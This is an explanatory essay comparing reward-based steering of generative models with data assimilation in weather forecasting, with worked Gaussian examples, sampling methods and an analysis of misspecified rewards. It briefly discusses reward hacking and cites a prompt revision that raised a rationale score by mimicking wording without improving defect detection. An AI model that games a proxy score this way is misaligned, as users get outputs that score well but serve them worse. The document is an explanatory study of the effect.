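# What numerical weather prediction teaches about steering generative models with a misspecified reward

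## How is steering by a reward like correcting a forecast with observations?

A generative model draws samples, such as sentences, images or molecules, from a probability distribution it has learned from data. Users often want only some of the outputs a model can produce, such as answers without insults or proofs without gaps. One way to get them is steering, which uses a reward function to score outputs and changes the sampling procedure so that high-scoring outputs appear more often. Steering happens at generation time and leaves the parameters of the original model, called the base model, unchanged.

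A reward is a proxy for the quality its designers care about. When the two differ, the reward is misspecified, and raising the score can make the outputs worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Weather forecasters have worked for decades on a problem with the same mathematical form. In a procedure called data assimilation, they correct a forecast with measurements, knowing that the measurements contain errors, that the forecasting model is imperfect, and that they can run the model only a limited number of times.

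### The assimilation cycle

A weather model computes the future atmosphere from the present one, so it needs the current wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid that covers the globe. Weather stations, aircraft, balloons, ships and satellites cover the Earth unevenly, and their readings contain errors. For the places they miss, a weather centre already has a decent guess in the short-range forecast it made from its previous estimate of the atmosphere. Data assimilation adjusts that forecast towards the latest observations while allowing for the uncertainty in both, as the *Fact sheet* from ECMWF (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts) explains. The forecast before this correction is also called the background, and the corrected estimate is called the analysis.

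The next forecast starts from the analysis, and the cycle repeats with new observations. At ECMWF each cycle covers 12 hours. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), observations from 09 to 21 UTC go into the noon analysis and those from 21 to 09 UTC into the midnight one. ECMWF uses 4D-Var, a method that searches for the starting state whose evolution over the 12-hour window best fits both the earlier forecast and the observations. *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction* (Bonavita and Lean, 2021) reports that most other global centres also use 4D-Var, with windows of 6 to 12 hours.

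Hamill (2004), in *Ensemble-Based Atmospheric Data Assimilation*, starts from a probability distribution over all possible states of the atmosphere. Observations narrow this distribution, and running the model forward usually widens it again because the atmosphere is chaotic and the model is imperfect. The observations are incorporated using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each state before the observations (the prior) by the probability of the observed readings if that state were the true one (the likelihood), then rescales the results so they sum to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior. In Hamill's example, a two-variable forecast has two separate peaks of probability, and updating it with a single measurement of the first variable raises the peak that agrees with the measurement and lowers the other.

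Nobody can carry out this calculation in full for a real atmosphere. Hamill's example had two variables and used a grid of 100 by 100 points. With 100 variables, the same resolution would require 100 to the power of 100 probability values, and the state in ECMWF's current system has on the order of a billion variables. Weather centres therefore represent the distribution with a sample of forecasts, called an ensemble, which they produce by running the forecast several times from slightly different starting states. Each run is called a member of the ensemble, or a particle.

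A forecasting centre can use the spread of its ensemble to judge how far to trust its own forecast on a given day. According to ECMWF's review of its first fifty years of assimilation, the centre used to estimate forecast errors from long-term statistics, which were inaccurate where the weather was changing fast, as in a developing cyclone. Since 2010 it has run an ensemble of parallel assimilations, each with slightly perturbed observations and model, and it now gives observations more weight where the members disagree. In an experiment on the tropical cyclone Aere, near the Philippines in May 2011, using the ensemble's error estimates spread information from stations on land into the uncertain region north-east of the storm and placed the storm's centre more accurately.

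Even so, ECMWF's review concludes that with a billion variables, only algorithms that assume Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors and mild nonlinearity are workable. The formula for the Gaussian case is therefore central to operational systems.

### The update in one variable

Suppose the forecast for a single quantity x is a Gaussian with mean m and variance P, written N(m, P). An instrument then returns the reading a, equal to the true value plus a random error with mean zero and variance R. Leaving out constants, Bayes' rule gives

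posterior(x) ∝ exp( −(x − m)²/2P ) × exp( −(x − a)²/2R ).

The exponent is quadratic in x, so the posterior is Gaussian as well. Collecting the terms in x² shows that its inverse variance is 1/P + 1/R: the precisions of forecast and observation add up. Collecting the terms in x gives a mean of (m/P + a/R) / (1/P + 1/R), an average of forecast and reading in which each counts in proportion to its precision. Define the gain as

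K = P / (P + R),

and both results take the form that forecasters use:

new mean = m + K(a − m), new variance = (1 − K)P.

The innovation, a − m, is the part of the reading that the forecast did not predict. The gain is the fraction of this gap that the update closes. If the instrument is very accurate (R near zero), the gain is near one and the analysis nearly equals the reading, while if the instrument is very poor, the gain is near zero and the forecast barely changes.

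The reading a appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance, so an observation far from the forecast narrows the distribution exactly as much as one that matches it. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* that the covariance in the full Kalman filter, the many-variable version of this update, also evolves independently of the data. This is correct as long as P and R are correct, because in a Gaussian model those two variances already determine how far the observation is likely to be from the forecast.

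With many variables, P and R become matrices, and another matrix converts the state into what the instruments would read. The gain has the same form as before. Because of the correlations in P, it also uses a reading at one place to correct the forecast at neighbouring places that no instrument observed.

### A reward as a likelihood

The other half of the comparison is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to increase the reward its texts receive. If they maximised the reward alone, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring text. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for moving away from the base model. For a new distribution q and a base model p, KL(q ‖ p) is the average, over samples from q, of log q(x)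 − log p(x). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q puts more probability where p has little.

The objective, with r(x) for the reward and β for the size of the penalty, is then

J(q) = E[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p),

where E is the average over samples x from q. Which q maximises it? Writing out the divergence and pulling −β to the front gives

J(q) = −β E[ log q(x) − log( p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ].

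The product inside the second logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its total Z, and let π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Substituting this in leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π).

Nothing in the first term depends on q. The second term is never positive, and it reaches zero only when q equals π. So π is the optimum: the base model's probability, multiplied by the exponential of the scaled reward and renormalised. This is the tilted distribution. With the reward strength λ = 1/β it reads

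π(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ r(x)),

which is Bayes' rule with the base model as prior and exp(λ × reward) in the place of the likelihood.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument for language models, building on earlier work that treats control problems as inference problems. Its appendix makes the likelihood explicit. If the reward r(x) never exceeds zero, exp(r(x)) lies between zero and one, and we can treat it as the probability of a yes-or-no event given the text x. For example, when r(x) is the log-probability that x is inoffensive, the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on inoffensiveness.

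The assimilation literature has the same theorem in different terms. Bach and colleagues prove that the posterior is the one distribution that minimises its KL divergence from the prior minus the expected log-likelihood. Replacing the log-likelihood with λ times the reward and flipping the sign gives the objective for training language models, up to a factor of β.

Korbak and colleagues derived their result for a method that retrains the model, whereas steering leaves the model unchanged, but both have the same target distribution, π. Retraining adjusts the parameters to bring the model's distribution close to π. Methods that act at generation time try to draw samples from π directly, the simplest by discarding unacceptable outputs and trying again. Korbak and colleagues regard this separation between the target and the method of reaching it as the main advantage of the Bayesian view, because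 it distinguishes two ways to fail. The target may be wrong because the reward does not capture what people want, or the sampler may not reproduce a correct target.

### The running example

A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let x be a measurable property of an output, such as its length in standardised units. The base model produces x from N(0, 1), so m = 0 and P = 1. The reward is r(x) = −(x − 4)²/2, which peaks at 4, and its strength is λ = 1. Users most prefer x = 1, but the reward does not reflect this.

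The factor exp(λ r(x)) has the same form as the Gaussian likelihood of a reading a = 4 with error variance R = 1/λ = 1. The gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the tilted distribution has mean 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and variance 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The penalised objective confirms the result. The average reward is −8.5 under the base model and −2.25 under N(2, 0.5). The KL penalty for N(2, 0.5) is 2.10, so its total is −4.35, which equals log Z. Shifting the base model to the same mean without narrowing it, to N(2, 1), gives an average reward of −2.5 and a KL penalty of 2. The total is −4.5, which is slightly worse, so the narrowing is part of the optimum. As λ grows without limit, the gain approaches one, the mean approaches 4 and the variance approaches zero, so the distribution concentrates on the single highest-scoring output, the same one that maximising the reward without a penalty would give.

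Steering also changes properties that the reward doesn't measure, just as an observation is used to correct the forecast at neighbouring grid points. If a second property has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with x in the base model, steering x from 0 to 2 raises the second property's average from 0 to 1.6.

### When the tilted distribution is the true posterior

Any reward for which Z is finite defines a tilted distribution, but that distribution may not be the correct posterior for any measurement. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (Hammoud, 2026) addresses this question for weather-type problems. It treats one assimilation step as a reinforcement-learning task in which the action is to choose a distribution for the analysis. If the objective is the expected log-likelihood of the observations minus the KL divergence from the forecast,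 the unique best action is the Bayesian posterior, under mild conditions that keep the quantities finite.

The optimum is the posterior only if the reward equals the log-likelihood up to a constant, the divergence is measured from the actual forecast, and the two are weighted correctly. If the weighting is wrong, the optimum is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power other than one. The learner must also be able to represent the posterior; otherwise it ends up with the closest distribution it can represent.

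A generic error score fails the condition on the reward. Hammoud's example is the root-mean-square error between state and observation, which was the basis of the reward in earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues. They trained a learning system to correct two small chaotic test models, Lorenz-63 and Lorenz-96, and it compared well with the ensemble Kalman filter, the standard ensemble version of the Gaussian update. Hammoud does not dispute that result, but argues that it doesn't justify calling the system's outputs samples from the posterior. Rewarding low error under a KL penalty gives the forecast distribution multiplied by exp(−λ × error), which generally differs from the posterior. The exception is the squared error divided by twice the observation-error variance, because that is the negative log-likelihood of Gaussian noise.

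The running example shows how much this can matter. For one variable and one reading, the root-mean-square error is the distance |x − 4|. Replacing the quadratic reward with −|x − 4|, which has the same peak, and keeping λ the same gives a tilted distribution with mean 1.00 and variance 0.99, compared with 2 and 0.5 for the quadratic reward. The distance score pulls with the same force however far away the peak is, so it shifts the base model by about one unit and hardly narrows it. (The mean now matches the true optimum only by coincidence, since it would still be about 1 if the peak were at 5.) Which score is right depends on the instrument's errors. The quadratic score suits Gaussian errors, and the distance score suits errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A forecaster can examine the instrument to find out which applies.

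### The correspondences

The left-hand column below uses the standard vocabulary of assimilation, in which the forecast density is the prior and the analysis density is the posterior (*State-of-the-art stochastic data assimilation methods for high-dimensional non-Gaussian problems*, 2018).

| Weather forecasting | Steering a generative model | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast (prior), N(m, P) | Base model | N(0, 1) |
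| True state of the atmosphere | Output that is best in true quality | 1 |
| Observation, a | Peak of the reward | 4 |
| Likelihood of the observation | exp(λ × reward) | exp(−(x − 4)²/2) |
| Observation-error variance, R | 1/λ | 1 |
| Innovation, a − m | Distance from the base model's mean to the reward's peak | 4 |
| Gain, P/(P + R) | λP/(1 + λP) | 0.5 |
| Analysis (posterior) | Tilted distribution | N(2, 0.5) |
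| Ensemble of forecasts | Set of samples generated in parallel | – |
| Next forecast | Next stretch of an unfinished output | – |

The rows for R, the innovation and the gain are exact only for a quadratic reward and a Gaussian base model. A learned reward over whole texts has no single error variance and may have many peaks, though the tilted distribution is still defined the same way. The last row is the loosest comparison, and applies when a sampler scores partial outputs and continues from the better ones, alternating between updating and generating as the weather cycle alternates between updating and forecasting.

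### A measurement and a chosen function

A likelihood and the exponential of a reward play the same mathematical role, but they have different origins. When an instrument measures the temperature of the atmosphere, its reading depends on the actual temperature and on noise, so a different temperature would have made other readings likely. The lecture notes *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* (2018) derive the likelihood from how the state produces the data and how the noise behaves, neither of which the statistician controls. The noise variance R describes a real instrument, so a forecaster's estimate of it can be wrong. Hamill also assumes that errors at different times are independent, and warns that satellite instruments with lasting biases may violate this assumption.

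A reward is a function that someone wrote down or trained. In the derivation by Korbak and colleagues, the "evidence" is that the model is optimal for the reward, which is assumed and never observed. They describe a reward model as a proxy for human preferences that depends on who is hired to annotate and what instructions they are given. Those preferences also differ between people. In two of the projects they cite, annotators agreed with each other 68 and 72 percent of the time. The reward strength is a setting that someone has to choose, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far offers little guidance on choosing settings of this kind.

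In the running example, tilting by the reward has the same effect as correcting a forecast with a reading of 4 from an instrument with a standard error of 1, when the true value is 1. An unbiased thermometer with Gaussian errors and the same standard error would be off by at least 3 about once in 370 readings, and its next reading would probably be much closer to 1. The reward, however, peaks at 4 no matter how many times the sampler evaluates it.

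## How do the sampling methods carry out the update?

Nobody can compute the tilted distribution of a real language or image model directly, because its normalising constant Z sums over every possible output. A developer can usually draw outputs from the base model and compute the reward of each one. Some methods also need unfinished outputs or the derivative of the reward. Four families of methods work within these limits, and each has a counterpart in weather forecasting.

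### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N independent outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the density of the result relative to the base model as N F(x)^(N−1), where F(x) is the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher than x. The tilted distribution instead multiplies the base model's density by exp(λ r(x))/Z.

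Since N F(x)^(N−1) equals N exp((N−1) log F(x)), best-of-N is also a tilt, with the logarithm of the output's rank as its reward and N − 1 as its strength. It therefore depends only on the order of the scores. In the running example, the quadratic reward and the distance score −|x − 4| rank outputs in the same order, so best-of-N returns the same output for both, even though tilting by them gives distributions with means of 2 and 1, respectively.

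Best-of-N needs 27 draws for its average winner to reach 2, the mean of the tilted distribution N(2, 0.5), and the winner's variance is then about 0.25, half that of the tilted distribution. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most log N − (N−1)/N, and equals it when no two outputs tie. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier papers gave this formula as exact and later proofs showed it to be an upper bound. For N = 27 the formula gives 2.33, against 2.10 for the tilted distribution. The average reward is −2.13, so the penalised total is −4.46, a little below the optimum of −4.35.

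Best-of-N can require many draws. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N, each additional unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many draws, and the base model produces a value above 4 only about once in 31,600 draws. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) reports the same drawback for generated molecules. Under strong tilts, best-of-N achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than the faster method the paper proposes, but it required N times the computation.

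As the number of draws grows, best-of-N moves past a tilted distribution of fixed strength, towards the single top-scoring output. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* fixes this by choosing the final output at random from the n draws, with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). The divergence of the tilted distribution from the resulting one is at most log(1 + C/n), where C is the variance of exp(λ × reward) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. In the running example C is 15.6, so the bound is 0.15 for 100 draws and 0.016 for 1,000.

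The weather equivalent of best-of-N would be to run N forecasts and keep only the one closest to the latest reading. This rule would ignore the instrument's error variance R, because R determines how much better one forecast fits than another but not which fits best. The soft version of best-of-N uses R, through λ = 1/R, and amounts to a single weighting step of a particle filter.

### Particle methods

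A particle filter runs an ensemble of forecasts to the time of an observation and weights each member by the likelihood of that observation. It then resamples, drawing a new ensemble with replacement, so members with large weights appear several times and members with tiny weights usually disappear. The filter runs the new ensemble forward to the next observation. *Particle filters for high-dimensional geoscience applications* (2018) reviews the versions geoscientists use.

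In steering, the particles are unfinished outputs. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for text, which extends every particle by some tokens, updates the particle's weight, and resamples if the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold. The effective sample size is one over the sum of the squared normalised weights, and it measures how many equally weighted particles the population is equivalent to. The target in that paper is the distribution of a larger language model, which takes the place of the reward, but the three operations are the same.

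To see one round in numbers, suppose the base model builds x in two steps, each adding an independent Gaussian amount with variance 0.5. The finished x then follows N(0, 1) as before. An unfinished output u should count in proportion to the average of exp(r) over all the ways the base model might finish it. That average is proportional to exp(−(4 − u)²/3), because the variance of 0.5 still to come adds to the error variance of 1. Four particles after the first step might look like this:

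| Unfinished output u | exp(−(4 − u)²/3) | Weight | Expected copies | One possible draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.0 | 0.0048 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0169 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.0606 | 0.73 | 2.92 | 3 |

The effective sample size is 1.7 out of 4, low enough to trigger resampling under most thresholds. Resampling leaves one particle at 0.5 and three at 1.1, all with equal weight. Suppose the second step moves them to 0.7, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.0. Each final weight is exp(r) for the finished output divided by the halfway score of the particle it came from. After normalization, the weights are 0.07, 0.03, 0.26 and 0.64. The weighted average of the outputs is 1.77, compared with a mean of 2 for the tilted distribution.

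We divide by the halfway score because it has already influenced which particles survived. This leaves each path with a total weight of exp(r), whatever the halfway score was. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same method in Feynman–Kac steering, which applies particle methods to diffusion models. One of its weighting rules is the exponential of the change in estimated reward since the last step. As the number of particles grows, the weighted population converges to the tilted distribution even if the halfway scores are crude. With few particles, though, these scores determine which outputs get finished. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that uneven weights and inaccurate scores reduce diversity in practice.

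A real model has no formula for the halfway score, so *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance* (2026) estimates it by finishing each particle several times and taking the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. It resamples only every fourth step to save computation. For text, *Sampling for Quality* (2026) shows that this lookahead weighting is optimal, because it gives the unfinished outputs exactly the distribution they would have under the tilted target.

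A process reward model, trained to score unfinished outputs such as the first steps of a proof, takes less computation. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) states how accurate the model must be in terms of its Bellman error, the mismatch between the score of an unfinished output and what the scores one step later imply for it. If that error is at most of order 1/T for a reasoning process of T steps, particle methods need computation polynomial in T instead of exponential. Process reward models can also be overconfident early on, which shrinks the particle population, as *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports for mathematical problems.

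Scoring partway also reduces the number of particles needed. Emara and colleagues bound the mean squared error of one weighting step by a constant divided by the number of particles. The constant grows with the mismatch between the distribution that proposes samples and the target. In the running example, weighting finished draws from the base model gives a constant of 16.6, while weighting in the two steps above gives about 5 for the first step and 6 for the second. The bound covers only a single round, so it leaves out errors that build up across rounds as particles come to share ancestors.

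### Gradient guidance

Best-of-N and particle methods select among outputs the base model generates, while gradient guidance changes how the model generates them. Guidance applies mainly to diffusion and flow models, which turn random noise into samples such as images, molecules or weather maps.

To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to real examples and teach a neural network to predict the clean example from the noisy one. To generate a sample, they start from pure noise and remove a little at a time. The score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy samples, determines the direction of each step. For noise of variance s², the score at a noisy state v equals (average clean sample given v, minus v)/s², so the sampler can compute it from the network's prediction. A flow model learns a velocity that carries noise to a sample along a smooth path.

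Steering requires the score of the tilted distribution at every noise level. Define

h(v) = E[ exp(λ r(x)) | v ],

the average over all finished outputs x that the base model could produce from v. This is the Doob h-function, and it is the same quantity as the ideal halfway score in the particle example. If we tilt the clean distribution and then add noise, Bayes' rule gives the density at v as p(v) h(v)/Z, where p(v) is the density of noisy samples from the base model. Taking logarithms and differentiating, we get

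tilted score = ∇ log p(v) + ∇ log h(v).

The base model supplies ∇ log p(v), so the method only adds ∇ log h(v). With the exact h and small enough steps, every run produces a sample from the tilted distribution without a population of particles. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for flow models.

In practice, h can't be computed exactly because it averages over every possible way to finish the output. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) describes estimating the gradient of h as the central difficulty. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards.

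The approximation that requires the least computation replaces the average over finished outputs with the reward of the average finished output, which the network predicts in one step. In the running example, take a state v = 0 with noise of variance 1. The finished x then has mean v/2 = 0 and variance 0.5. The exact correction is (4 − v/2)/3 = 1.33, while the shortcut gives (4 − v/2)/2 = 2.00, which is 50% larger. The shortcut treats the finished output as known, so it leaves out the variance of 0.5 that should make the correction smaller. The error is largest at the start of generation and disappears as the noise does. Jain and colleagues found that for a simple two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the one-step predictions were close to random at high noise but accurate near the end.

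Another approach is to simulate a few complete outputs from v and average their exponentiated rewards. This converges to exact guidance as the number of simulations grows, but with the few that developers can run in practice, the guidance is too strong. If the sampler differentiates this average, it must propagate derivatives back through the whole generation process, and *Steepest Guidance* (2026) singles out the amount of computation this takes. A third option is to train a separate network to predict h for each reward. The sampler uses only the gradient of h, and *WEIRDO* (2026) warns that a small error in h does not guarantee a small error in its gradient.

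Some rewards have no derivative, such as the output of a molecular docking program. In *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by differentiating the known Gaussian formula for the model's random step from v. They simulate many completions, weight the random first step of each by that completion's final score, and average. This average estimates ∇h, and dividing it by the estimate of h gives the correction. When almost no completion scores well, the estimate of h is near zero and the ratio becomes very large, so they set a minimum value for the denominator.

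Particle weights can correct the error left by an imperfect gradient. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (Howard and Nüsken, 2026) describes how this works for an ordinary reward. The gradient pushes each particle towards higher reward, and a running weight measures how far the particle's path departs from the intended one. With many particles and small steps, the weighted population follows the tilted distribution, which the gradient alone would have missed.

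The closest weather method is 4D-Var, which also follows a gradient. Hodyss and Morzfeld (2025), in *Using Diffusion Models to do Data Assimilation*, write its cost function as half the sum of two terms, the squared misfit to the observations divided by R and the squared distance from the forecast divided by the forecast variance. For the running example, the cost function is (x − 4)²/2 + x²/2, which is smallest at x = 2, the peak of the tilted distribution. Classical 4D-Var returns only this value, with no spread, because it does not draw samples.

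### Ensemble Kalman methods

The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994, does return samples. It applies the Gaussian update to each member of an ensemble and estimates the forecast variance P from the members themselves:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + K(a + εᵢ − xᵢ), with K = P/(P + R).

Each εᵢ is a random number with variance R, so each member gets a different reading. In the running example K is 0.5, so without this noise every member would move halfway to 4 and the variance would fall from 1 to (1 − K)²P = 0.25. The noise adds K²R = 0.25, which brings the variance to the correct 0.5. A large ensemble therefore follows N(2, 0.5), the tilted distribution. Perturbing the forecast and the observations also turns 4D-Var into a sampler. Hodyss and Morzfeld show that in the linear Gaussian case an ensemble of such minimisations, like the one ECMWF runs, reduces to this update.

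Often an instrument does not measure the state directly, and a computer model G(x) has to predict what it would read. Iglesias, Law and Stuart (2012), in *Ensemble Kalman Methods for Inverse Problems*, use the gain

K = C_xG / (C_GG + R),

where C_xG is the sample covariance between the members and their predicted readings, and C_GG is the sample variance of those readings. (With many variables, the division becomes a matrix inverse.) Nobody has to differentiate G, because the covariances do the work of fitting a straight line through the pairs of x and G(x). Take members at 1, 2 and 3 and G(x) = x², so the predicted readings are 1, 4 and 9. The line has slope 4, which is the derivative of x² at the middle member. If the instrument reads 6 with R = 1, the gain is 4/17.3 = 0.23, and before any perturbation the middle member moves from 2 to 2.46, close to the square root of 6.

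The update is exact with unlimited members if G is linear and all the distributions are Gaussian. If G is nonlinear, adding members gives a more precise estimate of a linear approximation to G, but it remains an approximation. Iglesias and colleagues prove that every estimate remains a linear combination of the initial members, so an ensemble of 50 can adjust a state of a billion variables in at most 49 independent directions. Weather centres usually loosen this restriction by damping the correlations between distant places.

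Zheng, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman Diffusion Guidance*, brought the method into generative modelling. They wanted to reconstruct images and physical fields from indirect measurements y when G is a simulator they can run but not differentiate. Their algorithm generates J particles together and repeats three operations:

1. Move each particle x_j one ordinary denoising step, without looking at the measurements.
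2. Run the base model from each particle to a finished output x̂_j, and compute its predicted measurements G(x̂_j).
3. Add to each particle a step size times (1/J) Σ_k ⟨G(x̂_k) − Ḡ, y − G(x̂_j)⟩ (x_k − x̄), where the bars denote averages over the particles.

The bracket is an inner product weighted by the inverse of the measurement-noise covariance. It is positive when particle k's prediction differs from the average prediction in the direction that would move particle j's prediction toward the measurement. Particle j then moves in the direction from the average particle to particle k. The sum approximates the particles' covariance times the gradient of the log-likelihood.

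Zheng and colleagues report large improvements over competing methods on hard cases, such as recovering an image from measurements that lack phase information. For a computationally demanding fluid simulator, their method also needed much less computation than other derivative-free methods. However, a few extreme measurements can dominate the correction. *Robust Ensemble Guidance for Scientific Inverse Problems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by rescaling and clipping.

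Two features limit its use as a sampler for a tilted distribution. Zheng and colleagues aim for the most probable output given the measurements, so the spread of their particles does not measure uncertainty. *Ensemble Kalman Sampling and Diffusion Prior in Tandem* finds that derivative-free methods with diffusion models often miss the true posterior even when the problem is linear and Gaussian. It proposes an alternating scheme that provably converges to the posterior as the number of particles grows. The update also needs a target reading, not just a score. A squared misfit includes one, but for a preference model someone would first have to choose a target score to use as the reading.

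### Weather and fluid models that already use these samplers

Researchers have started to assimilate weather and fluid data with diffusion models, so the two fields now share algorithms as well as equations. Hodyss and Morzfeld argue that whether such a model could replace an entire assimilation system depends on its prior. A diffusion model trained on a long record of past weather has a climatological prior, which describes what the atmosphere is generally like. A normal assimilation cycle instead uses a forecast as its prior, which contains information from all the earlier observations. In their linear Gaussian analysis, the forecast prior gives the smallest errors, but a diffusion system that targets the same posterior as today's ensemble methods has to be retrained at every cycle.

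A generative model that takes the previous state as input can carry some of this information forward. Mücke and Sanderse (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Bayesian Data Assimilation with Generative Models*, train models to sample a system's next state from its current one, then steer each sample towards the new observations. The exact correction is the gradient of the log of the average likelihood given the current noisy state. This average is the Doob h-function with a likelihood in place of exp(λ × reward). They show that the same correction works for diffusion models, flow models and a related family, stochastic interpolants. To compute it, they replace the likelihood at each noise level with a Gaussian whose variance includes the uncertainty from the remaining noise. The point-estimate shortcut omits this uncertainty, which explains the gap between 1.33 and 2.00 in the running example.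 The approximation is exact for linear Gaussian systems, and they also tested it on turbulent two-dimensional flow and airflow through a city, with up to about 10,000 variables.

A new observation also changes the probability of the earlier states, so a full Bayesian update gives less weight to members that predicted it badly. Feeding each steered sample into the next forecast step leaves out this reweighting. *SURGE*, a particle filter built on a pretrained diffusion forecaster, guides each forecast with the likelihood of the observations, computes importance weights for the whole path from noise to forecast, and resamples. Howard and Nüsken use the same combination of guidance and reweighting to steer models of protein shape.

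## What does a wrong reward do when the sampling is exact?

If a sampler draws exactly from the tilted distribution, any gap between its outputs and what users want comes from the reward. A reward can peak in the wrong place, be weighted more heavily than its accuracy justifies, leave out some aspects of quality, or contain occasional enormous errors. Forecasters have the same four problems with observations: instruments have biases, assumed error variances are too small, station networks have gaps, and a few readings are grossly wrong.

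### A peak in the wrong place

In the running example, the reward peaks at 4 instead of 1. A correct reward of the same strength would move the mean from 0 to K × 1, but the flawed one moves it to K × 4, an error of K × 3. At λ = 1 the result is N(2, 0.5) instead of N(0.5, 0.5), so the mean is wrong but the variance is the same. Similarly, a biased thermometer shifts an analysis by K times the bias and leaves the computed uncertainty unchanged.

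The damage depends on the reward strength. The expected squared distance from the best output, 1, is the squared error of the mean plus the variance:

(4K − 1)² + (1 − K) = 16K² − 9K + 2.

| λ | Gain K | Mean | Variance | Average reward | Expected squared distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −8.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.13 | 0.72 | −4.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −2.25 | 1.50 |
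| 1.29 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 0.44 | −1.75 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.20 | −0.42 | 5.04 |
| No limit | 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |

The expected squared distance is smallest at K = 9/32, or λ of about 0.39. Beyond λ of about 1.29, steering is worse than not steering, although the average reward keeps rising. Weak steering helps here only because the best output lies between the base model's mean and the reward's peak. If users preferred −1, the expected squared distance would be 16K² + 7K + 2, and any steering would increase it.

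A constant error in the reward does not change the sampled distribution. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every weight by exp(λc), which cancels in the normalisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-N.

### A reward strength that is too high

Since λ = 1/R, choosing a strength amounts to assuming an error variance. Suppose the best output varies from prompt to prompt around the base model's mean with variance P = 1, and the reward's peak misses it by a random amount with mean zero and variance R. The mean of the tilted distribution then has an expected squared error of

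(1 − K)²P + K²R.

If R is really 4, the right strength is λ = 0.25, which gives K = 0.2 and an error of 0.8, equal to the variance of the tilted distribution. At λ = 1 the variance is only 0.5, but the error is 1.25, higher than the error of 1 without steering.

Eyre and Hilton (2010), in *Beyond optimal estimation*, used this formula at the UK's Met Office to study what happens when the assumed forecast variance is wrong. They warn of a "danger zone" in which the analysis is less accurate than the forecast it started from. When the assumed P and R are both 1, this happens whenever the true forecast variance is below 1/3, because the update moves a good forecast too far towards a noisy reading. If the observation variance is wrong instead, the same formula shows that the analysis is worse than the forecast when the true R exceeds P plus twice the assumed R, which is 3 here.

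Small mistakes matter much less. With P = R = 1, using a gain of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5 raises the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.52. Because the error changes so little near the optimal gain, this may partly explain why recalibrating forecast-error covariances at ECMWF had surprisingly little effect, as Fisher reports in *The Sensitivity of Analysis Errors to the Specification of Background Error Covariances*. Hilton and Eyre (2010) note in *The sensitivity of the suboptimal NWP analysis system* that operational systems usually ignore correlations between observation errors. These systems therefore treat two readings that share an error as independent evidence, which has the same effect as setting R too small.

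### Qualities that the reward leaves out

In 2022, Pan and colleagues divided misspecified rewards into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Misweighting gives the right goals the wrong relative importance. An ontological error measures a goal by the wrong concept, and a scope error measures it over too narrow a range of cases. Leaving a goal out is misweighting with a weight of zero.

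An unscored quality still changes when it is correlated with a scored one. In the running example, the average of the unscored second property moves from 0 to 1.6, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.68. If users want that property to be near 0, its expected squared distance from their preference rises from 1 to 3.24.

A gap in a weather network is less dangerous than a gap in a reward. The forecast-error correlations used to fill it relate the error at one place to the error at another. If they are right, the correction at the unobserved place improves the forecast there on average. The correlations in a base model describe which properties occur together in its outputs. They don't show whether users who want more of one property also want more of the other.

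*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an example from prompt optimisation, which changes a model's instructions instead of its samples. One revised prompt raised a score called rationale alignment from 23.1 to 80 percent by getting the model to mimic wording, but did not improve the model's precision at identifying defects.

### Selection favours errors

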